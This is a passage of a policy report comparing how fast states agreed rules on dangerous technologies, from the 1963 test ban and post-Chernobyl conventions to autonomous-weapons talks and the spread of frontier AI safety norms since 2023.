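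Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink (2010) compared 100 countries that had moved away from authoritarian rule or civil war, and found less repression afterwards in those that prosecuted officials, with a smaller deterrent effect in neighbouring countries. Selection is a problem here as well, because a government can put generals on trial only once it no longer fears them, and conduct in such a country would probably have improved anyway. The cascade of prosecutions has mostly not reached officials of powerful states. Belgium, whose courts could once try atrocities committed anywhere, narrowed its law in 2003 after American officials became targets and the United States objected.

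### Reading a fast count

A rush of ratifications is good evidence that governments no longer want to argue against a norm in public. It also suggests that most of them expect few adverse consequences from joining. That expectation is sometimes wrong, as it was for Pinochet, but the consequences can take ten years or more to appear.

The number of states that join a treaty is a poor guide to their conduct, since a treaty can gain members quickly because it requires little or because nobody enforces it. Which states join is more informative. A democracy with a poor record and independent courts exposes itself to lawsuits when it ratifies without major reservations, so it has probably decided to change. A dictatorship that ratifies on the same day takes a much smaller risk. For frontier AI, 65 governments could adopt a norm in a year, as they did with the children's convention, without affecting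 any AI developer, if none of the 65 has a leading developer within its jurisdiction or a regulator willing to act against one.

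## When have states agreed rules on dangerous technology within months?

States have agreed on rules for dangerous technology within months when the rule required little of them and somebody had already drafted most of it. The clearest examples are the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1986 convention on warning other countries about nuclear accidents. States took years to agree on rules that required more, even after far worse disasters, and never agreed on some of them.

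### The partial test ban

On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and produced a text by 25 July, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. The treaty took effect on 10 October, according to the treaty text in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 66 days after the signing and 100 days after Khrushchev's call.

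Those hundred days ended a dispute that had lasted nine years. In March 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and calls for a ban followed within weeks. The three governments opened talks on a ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. By early 1963 the United States would accept seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union offered three at most.

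The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It prohibits them only if radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's borders, according to the National Archives. Other countries can detect explosions in the air from a distance, so no inspections were needed. The United States and Britain had proposed a limited treaty of this kind in August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted much the same terms a year later, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two sides close to nuclear war.

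Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call the treaty the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between the two powers. It did little to slow that competition. Both could still test underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But they did stop testing in the atmosphere, which had alarmed the public. About 100 other states signed before the treaty took effect, though few of them had any prospect of building a bomb. France and China refused to join, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

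### Warnings after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation. By mid-May, both the G7 governments and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international warning system.

On 21 May 1986, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene government experts to do the drafting. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). In under four weeks they agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on emergency assistance. A special conference adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

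The experts already had voluntary guidelines on both subjects to work from. The IAEA had developed them after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but attempts to turn them into treaties had failed.

The notification convention obliges a state to tell affected countries at once about an accident whose radiation may cross a border. It requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens. It provides for no inspections, and in practice the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the radiation would matter to other countries. *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron, 2009) concludes that the two conventions show how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home. Italy and Saudi Arabia complained that the notification convention did not require states to report every accident. India objected that it left out accidents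 with nuclear weapons, but ratified it because the five nuclear powers had promised to report those as well.

The convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, but that date overstates how quickly states accepted it, because only three had to consent. Ratification dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* show that it then bound only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, and the last two had no nuclear power stations. The Soviet Union ratified that December, but the United States took until 1988 and Britain until 1990. According to the same dates, the convention did not reach 65 states until 1993, seven years after its adoption. The landmine ban took 17 months to reach the same number.

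Evidence of compliance is thin because serious accidents are rare. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had occurred. The levels were too low to endanger other countries, so Russia may have had no duty to report one.

Chernobyl also led to demands for common safety standards, but these took much longer to agree. The Convention on Nuclear Safety dates from 1994, eight years after the accident (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). Some members tried and failed to strengthen it after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. American experts acknowledged that compulsory major upgrades might force many older reactors to close (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Both efforts followed the same accident and involved the same agency and most of the same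 governments, so the comparison is good evidence that cost affects speed. It is imperfect because safety standards are also harder to write than a duty to report an accident.

### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed a framework convention that committed them to very little. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and ended on 16 September 1987, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

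In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The hole alarmed the public, so it probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol indirectly. Writers often credit it with producing the protocol, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet established its cause.

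The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pushed for strict limits on CFCs, while the European Community, home to several large exporters, resisted. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market to a national ban in 1978, and they preferred that foreign competitors face the same rules. CFCs accounted for only about 2% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer. In 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits, and it expected to have substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them.

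The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten extra years. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member had joined by 2009.

Two provisions dealt with states that might have preferred to stay out. The protocol could enter into force only once its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so no large consumer had to act alone. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out became more expensive as others joined, whereas with most weapons it becomes more advantageous.

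Members report their own production and trade, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

### When one power goes first

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers considered germs unreliable in battle and nuclear weapons sufficient for deterrence. Britain had already proposed a draft treaty that July. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time until March 1971. Negotiators finished the text that autumn, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

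The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, more than five years after Nixon renounced biological weapons. It required 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The US Senate delayed ratification because of a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

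The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Because the convention provided for no inspections, foreign governments could not prove their suspicions. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

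The second case began in November 2021, when Russia destroyed a satellite with a missile fired from the ground, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. Five months later the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of such missiles and urged other states to do the same, as Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) recounts. Governments did not have to negotiate a text because each makes its own statement. Compliance is also simple to check. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

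The United States gave up little by making this pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the country had not declared any intention to field a dedicated weapon of this type since the Cold War, and that the pledge still permits tests that don't destroy anything. The pledge also doesn't rule out developing such weapons or using them in a war.

Canada followed the United States in May 2022 in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests. New Zealand joined in July, and Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counted 34 followers in 2023. By January 2025 there were 37, about a fifth of UN members, and adoption had nearly stopped.

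In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, while China and Russia voted against it and India abstained (SpaceNews, 2023). Only 38 countries have pledged not to conduct these tests. The four critical states are China, Russia, India and the United States, the only countries that have ever carried out such tests. Of these, only the United States has made the pledge, and the other 37 countries that made it had never conducted a test. A few years without a test would not show that the pledge works, because the tests were already rare. The four states' most recent ones were in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021.

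### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombings of August 1945 were among the greatest shocks any technology has produced. By March 1946 a US government committee had drafted a scheme for international control of atomic energy, and in June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations. Under this plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

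The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It would not admit inspectors or give up its veto over punishments, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame emerging Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the United States kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

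Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the shock made leaders consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive. But it did not change what each side stood to lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the two powers keep their own bombs. According to Boudreaux, they could agree on it because by then each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading.

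### The pandemic agreement

Covid-19 emerged in December 2019 and killed millions of people, but governments did not set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. It held 13 formal rounds and finished a text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD (2025). The World Health Organization's members adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). In a committee vote the evening before, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia and Italy. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists all 11. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the United States would not take part, according to UN Geneva (2025).

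The agreement is not yet open for signature. Governments adopted it without settling the hardest part, an annex on what countries get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments insist that the duty to share samples and the right to vaccines, tests and medicines made from them must carry equal weight. They propose that each country or region keep control of its own data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the data. Some negotiators reply that companies may be able to get the sequences anyway.

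In May 2026 member states gave themselves up to another year to finish the annex to the pandemic agreement, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a deal. Negotiators reported considerable progress in November and will meet again from January to March, with a deadline of May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Even if they finish the annex on time, states will be able to sign the agreement only about seven and a half years after the COVID-19 outbreak, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

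The urgency has also faded. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

A less ambitious reform moved faster. In June 2024 the same governments amended the International Health Regulations, an existing treaty on reporting outbreaks, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. Amendments to those regulations bind every member that doesn't object in time, so governments didn't have to ratify them first.

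### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Who led | Cost to the main states | Earlier draft | How others check | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Low | Yes | From a distance | Underground tests |
| Nuclear accident warnings | IAEA, with support from both blocs | Very low | Guidelines | Radiation monitors | Not needed |
| Montreal Protocol | United States, Canada, Nordic countries | Moderate | Framework convention | Reports, air samples | In development |
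| Biological weapons | United States, Britain | Low, as most armies saw it | Yes | No regular means | Nuclear weapons |
| Anti-satellite pledge | United States | Low | Not needed | Tracking debris | Non-destructive tests, jamming |
| Baruch Plan | United States | Very high | Yes | Inspectors | None |
| Pandemic agreement | European governments, WHO | High and disputed | None | Mainly reports | None |

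None of the five successful cases required foreign inspectors on a state's territory. In four of them, states gave up little by agreeing, and in the fifth, the Montreal Protocol, companies expected to sell substitutes. Having a draft saves time, but it can't secure agreement on a rule that a critical state does not want, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which welcomes a planned US–China protocol to keep advanced AI models from terrorists, argues that states nearly always begin with narrow, practical rules and build on them. The Montreal Protocol grew that way, but a treaty against all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996, 33 years after the partial test ban, and has still not entered into force. A quick, narrow agreement can also relieve the public pressure that might have produced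 a wider one.

Among the candidate norms for frontier AI, a duty to warn other governments most resembles the 1986 convention. Verified limits on training, which would require access to a rival's facilities, are closer to the Baruch Plan.

### Do disasters speed agreement?

States sometimes agree rules on dangerous technology within months, but less often than the famous cases suggest. People who argue that a disaster will force governments to act mention Chernobyl and the ozone hole, but seldom the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. Governments took until 1993 to agree a global convention on major industrial accidents, and only about 20 have ratified it.

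Similar shocks have led to different responses. Of the three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations, Three Mile Island led to guidelines, Chernobyl to two treaties within five months, and Fukushima to a voluntary action plan but no new treaty. China's destruction of a satellite in 2007 left over 3,500 pieces of trackable debris, about twice as many as Russia's test in 2021, but no government gave up such tests until 2022. The fallout accident of 1954 did not produce a ban on nuclear tests. States agreed one nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no bomb exploded.

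The ten shocks considered here are Hiroshima, the 1954 fallout accident, the Cuban crisis, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, China's satellite test, Fukushima, Covid-19 and Russia's satellite test. Only three led to a new treaty text or a formal pledge within a year. One of the three was the anti-satellite pledge, which had seven adopters by then, including the United States. Three in ten is probably an overestimate, because shocks that produce treaties are easier to remember than those that don't. The list also leaves out agreements that needed no disaster, such as the ban on biological weapons.

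Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but only Chernobyl led states to agree rules within months, so the size of a shock does not explain the difference. Chernobyl exposed a specific failure, the lack of a warning, which a short rule could address, and the main governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted that rule. Covid-19 sharpened a conflict of interest between countries that had waited for vaccines, which wanted a guaranteed share next time, and countries that made them, which had learned how valuable it was to get them first.

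### Does leadership by a great power?

The United States led or helped lead five of the seven efforts in the table, with results ranging from complete failure to universal membership. It opposed the landmine ban, which still went from invitation to agreed text in 11 months. So leadership by one great power is neither necessary nor sufficient for speed. When it succeeds, allies are often the first to follow, as with the anti-satellite pledge, whose first six followers were all close American partners.

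In arms control, the decisive step was usually a reluctant rival changing its mind. Negotiators finished the text of the limited test ban about three weeks after the Soviet Union accepted one in July 1963. The biological weapons treaty took about six months after the Soviet Union agreed in March 1971 to a separate treaty on those weapons. The chemical weapons treaty, the only one of the three with inspectors, took five years after the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in August 1987. The talks had lasted between two and 19 years before these changes, and more drafting in that time would not have brought a treaty much closer.

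## Why has majority support not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, in a forum where any one of 128 states can block a decision. The United States and Russia oppose a treaty, and neither has reversed its position as the Soviet Union did on nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Campaigners count 98 states that support a treaty or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write one outside the forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but the countries with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

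### Thirteen years of talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began campaigning in April 2013 to ban autonomous weapons before armies had them, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. Later that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which talks on banning landmines had failed, agreed to discuss the subject. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

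By 2018 a majority of states in the group wanted a binding treaty, and many wanted a political declaration. Stop Killer Robots (2018) complained that because the group decides by consensus, it could recommend only that it keep exploring "options". In December 2021 the convention's five-yearly review conference also failed to agree on steps towards new law. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, named Britain, the United States, India and Russia among the states that had blocked progress in the expert talks just before the conference. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw "new hope" for treaty negotiations in 2022, but none began.

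A United Nations document records that in November 2023 the members told the experts to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. Supporters of a treaty had also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. The table shows the votes in its disarmament committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
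| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements, with a view to negotiating later |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations on an instrument |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, but the requests have become more demanding. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. The other four opponents in October 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The totals overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a voluntary document.

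The General Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations itself. Stop Killer Robots (2024) reports that some states worked to weaken the Assembly's 2024 resolution and so kept formal work inside the convention. Representatives of 96 states attended the May 2025 consultations in New York, but the consultations had no mandate to negotiate.

The experts produced a draft that would require "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it. A year later, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. With it, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which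 Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

### The decision of November 2026

The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 with two proposals before it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested 30 days of negotiations over two years to produce a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

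*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed behind closed doors. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. On the last night, its supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and voluntary provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

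On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the members will decide after the drafting ends. A single state can therefore block the experts' text or, if they agree on one, its adoption as law.

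The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, and Switzerland's foreign ministry defended its outcome as "a significant step forward". The ministry argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a binding treaty impossible, but acknowledged that most of the work was still to come (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the members had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

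The UN talks on autonomous weapons have advanced by one stage in three years. In 2023 the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to draft the instrument itself. But its legal force is as undecided as it was in 2023, and nobody has agreed that it will prohibit anything. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

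### A test of the one-third rule

More than one-third of all states were calling for a treaty by late 2021, when New Zealand joined 66 others. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states jointly called for urgent negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted at least 90 governments in favor of a treaty that May.

Growth since then is hard to measure because the counts define support differently. The campaign titled its November 2026 announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even if only two-thirds of them firmly want a treaty, they would make up about a third of the world's states.

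Support has been above one-third of states for five years without producing a treaty. This counts against the popular version of the one-third rule, in which a third is enough, but not against Finnemore and Sikkink's more cautious original. Speaking in favour of a treaty is also different from adopting the norm, since these governments have no treaty text to sign and most have given up nothing.

Seven months before states signed the landmine ban in 1997, 60 governments had declared their support for it, slightly fewer than supported a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2021. The number of supporters therefore can't explain why only the landmine campaign produced a treaty. Supporters of the landmine ban were already negotiating in their own conference, while supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty were still asking their opponents to agree to start negotiations.

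### Why the opponents have held out

The consensus rule let a few states block a treaty, but it does not explain why they wanted to. The convention's members have adopted protocols under the same rule, most recently in 2003. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had made them a standard weapon. No major power thought keeping those lasers was worth a public fight.

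Armies value autonomy partly because a drone that can recognise its own target can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and pilots. AI-assisted weapons have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Opponents of a treaty usually make a different argument in public. Russia contends that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. But Russia has also argued in a working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which suggests that military value lies behind at least some of the legal objections.

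Majority support has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons because major producers oppose one and the forum discussing it decides by consensus. Without the consensus rule, their opposition could not have stopped a treaty, as the landmine ban shows.

Disagreement about definitions slowed the talks for years. Engineers can add autonomy to many weapons, and some widely accepted ones already have it. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a mode in which it fires at incoming missiles automatically. A broad ban would cover such defences, while a narrow one could cover almost nothing. In 2018 China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off and that taught themselves new behaviour, which few generals would want. The definition was no longer the main obstacle by late 2026, since the experts agreed on one that September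 and the attempt to open treaty negotiations still failed eleven weeks later.

Campaigners also lack strong images of harm. A photograph of a child who has lost a leg to a landmine shows what the weapon does. But someone killed by an autonomous drone looks like someone killed by a piloted one, and investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a computer chose the target. There is also little sign that American or Russian leaders expect to lose power over the issue, although polls show broad support for rules. In a survey that Løvold cites, 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty, but agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and the Future of Life Institute, which helped produce the survey, campaigns for a treaty.

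The political scientist Charli Carpenter explains in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) why some problems attract international campaigns while similarly serious ones do not. A few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, choosing issues partly on merit but also on whether they fit the organisations' existing work, which allies they bring and whether a campaign looks winnable. In 2009, specialists founded a committee to promote limits on military robots, but the subject got a global campaign only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. Carpenter's theory explains this slow start better than the later deadlock, since by 2018 the gatekeepers were firmly committed and most governments in the expert group agreed with them.

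Several leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons, including its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, had worked on the landmine ban. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign copied the earlier ban's method, which suits autonomous weapons badly. Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, they argue, were recognisable objects with fairly specific uses, while autonomy is not a distinct object and may have much wider military benefits. They also think it risky to argue mainly that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because better software could weaken that argument. They recommend stressing human dignity, meaning that a machine should not decide to kill a person however accurate it is, and having states require human control instead of banning a category of weapon.

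Negotiators have partly followed that advice. The experts' draft centred on human judgment and control. However, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The new approach made a common text easier to write, but it did not persuade the United States or Russia. Rosert and Sauer are probably right that the method used against landmines is poorly suited to autonomous weapons, but a better-designed campaign would still have faced two military powers with a veto and a strong interest in the technology.

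### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried a less demanding approach than a treaty. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There the United States presented a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which is voluntary and bans no weapons. Endorsers promise to use the technology in line with international law, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, test it, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

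By late November 2024, 21 months after its launch, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That is about 30% of UN members, and it does not include Russia or China. Endorsement was quick because a government could join without a ratification vote and without giving up any weapons. Promising to follow existing law also adds little for a state that already says it does.

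The REAIM summits have lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague. About as many endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The drop may reflect the more concrete wording of the 2026 text rather than a change of mind by the same governments, but it shows that support can shrink even for a nonbinding declaration.

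### Leaving the consensus forum

Treaty supporters have at least three ways around the veto. They could hold an independent conference, as Canada did for landmines, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate. They could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members, currently 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with all states invited.

The 70 members that backed negotiations in September would be enough to call such a conference. But Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that their veto applies at the conference too. Some of the 70 may also be unwilling to act over American objections. According to Stop Killer Robots, the states calling for negotiations include some that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, and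 these have good reason to want their rivals to take part.

The General Assembly has previously adopted a treaty that a few states had blocked. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a conference from reaching consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

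A separate treaty could come sooner and have stronger rules, because the states negotiating it would not need Russia's agreement. Human Rights Watch argues from earlier disarmament treaties that a new one could also influence governments that refuse to join, by stigmatising the weapons. That influence would probably be weaker than it was for landmines. Investigators can dig up a mine and identify it, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire may depend on a software setting that outsiders can seldom inspect. An American or Russian commander could therefore break the norm without anyone being able to prove it.

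Supporters would also risk losing the few commitments the major powers might accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had joined the push for faster negotiations but still urged compromise in November, because leaving with nothing "would be terrible for the world". His argument is strongest if the United States and Russia might eventually accept modest binding rules, but after thirteen years there is little sign of that. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

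Waiting also carries risks. If supporters keep negotiating in the expert group, members cannot decide on a binding text until late 2028, more than fifteen years after the campaign began. By then, more armies are likely to have autonomous weapons, and some governments that support a treaty today may rely on them.

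## How far have frontier AI norms spread since 2023?

Only one of the five candidate norms for frontier AI has become binding national law anywhere. South Korea and the 27 members of the European Union require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the EU also requires them to report serious incidents. Those 28 countries are about a seventh of the world's states. No state has fully adopted the other four norms, which are outside testing, a duty to warn other governments, red lines and verified limits on training. Governments talk about AI far more than they did in 2023, but most of the statements they have endorsed create no obligations.

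### Counting adopters

The count starts in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The third column shows how many states had a binding national rule in force one, two and three years later. Promises, voluntary arrangements and laws below the national level appear separately.

| Norm | First state adopters | Binding rules after one, two and three years | Other steps by December 2026 | Main absentees |
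|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | EU members, August 2025 | 0, 27, 28 | Laws in three US states, promises by 20 companies | United States (nationally), China |
| Outside testing before release | None | 0, 0, 0 | Voluntary testing, mainly in the United States and Britain | United States, China |
| Duty to warn other governments | None | 0, 0, 0 | A US–China channel, agreed but undefined | Every other state |
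| Red lines | None | 0, 0, 0 | Statements by four nuclear powers on nuclear weapons | Russia |
| Verified limits on training | None | 0, 0, 0 | None | United States, China |

The figure of 28 states overstates how far the norms have spread. EU members adopted their rules through a single law, so the figure reflects only two decisions, one by the EU and one by South Korea. Neither law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. The EU leaves publication to a voluntary code of practice, and South Korean developers report to a ministry. Only South Korea has followed the EU since August 2025, so adoption is not accelerating as it would in a cascade.

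Counting countries also understates the reach of the rules, because very few countries have a leading developer. The EU's law applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, and California's SB 53 covers the large developers based in the state. Most of the leading American companies therefore have binding duties, even though the federal government has imposed none.

### From company frameworks to law

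Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Four more companies later made the same promises.

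The evaluator METR, which tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies with one in March 2025 and still 12 that December. By its count, at least eight of the 20 signatories, including the Chinese ones, had no framework ten months after the deadline. The earlier jump from three to 12 in ten months only resembles a small cascade, because the deadline bunched the adoptions, much as UN conferences bunched ratifications of human rights treaties.

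A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, turning some of its unilateral promises into recommendations for the whole industry. California's SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Legislators mostly copied what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS finds that the state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a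 model down completely, and none of the newer state bills contains that requirement.

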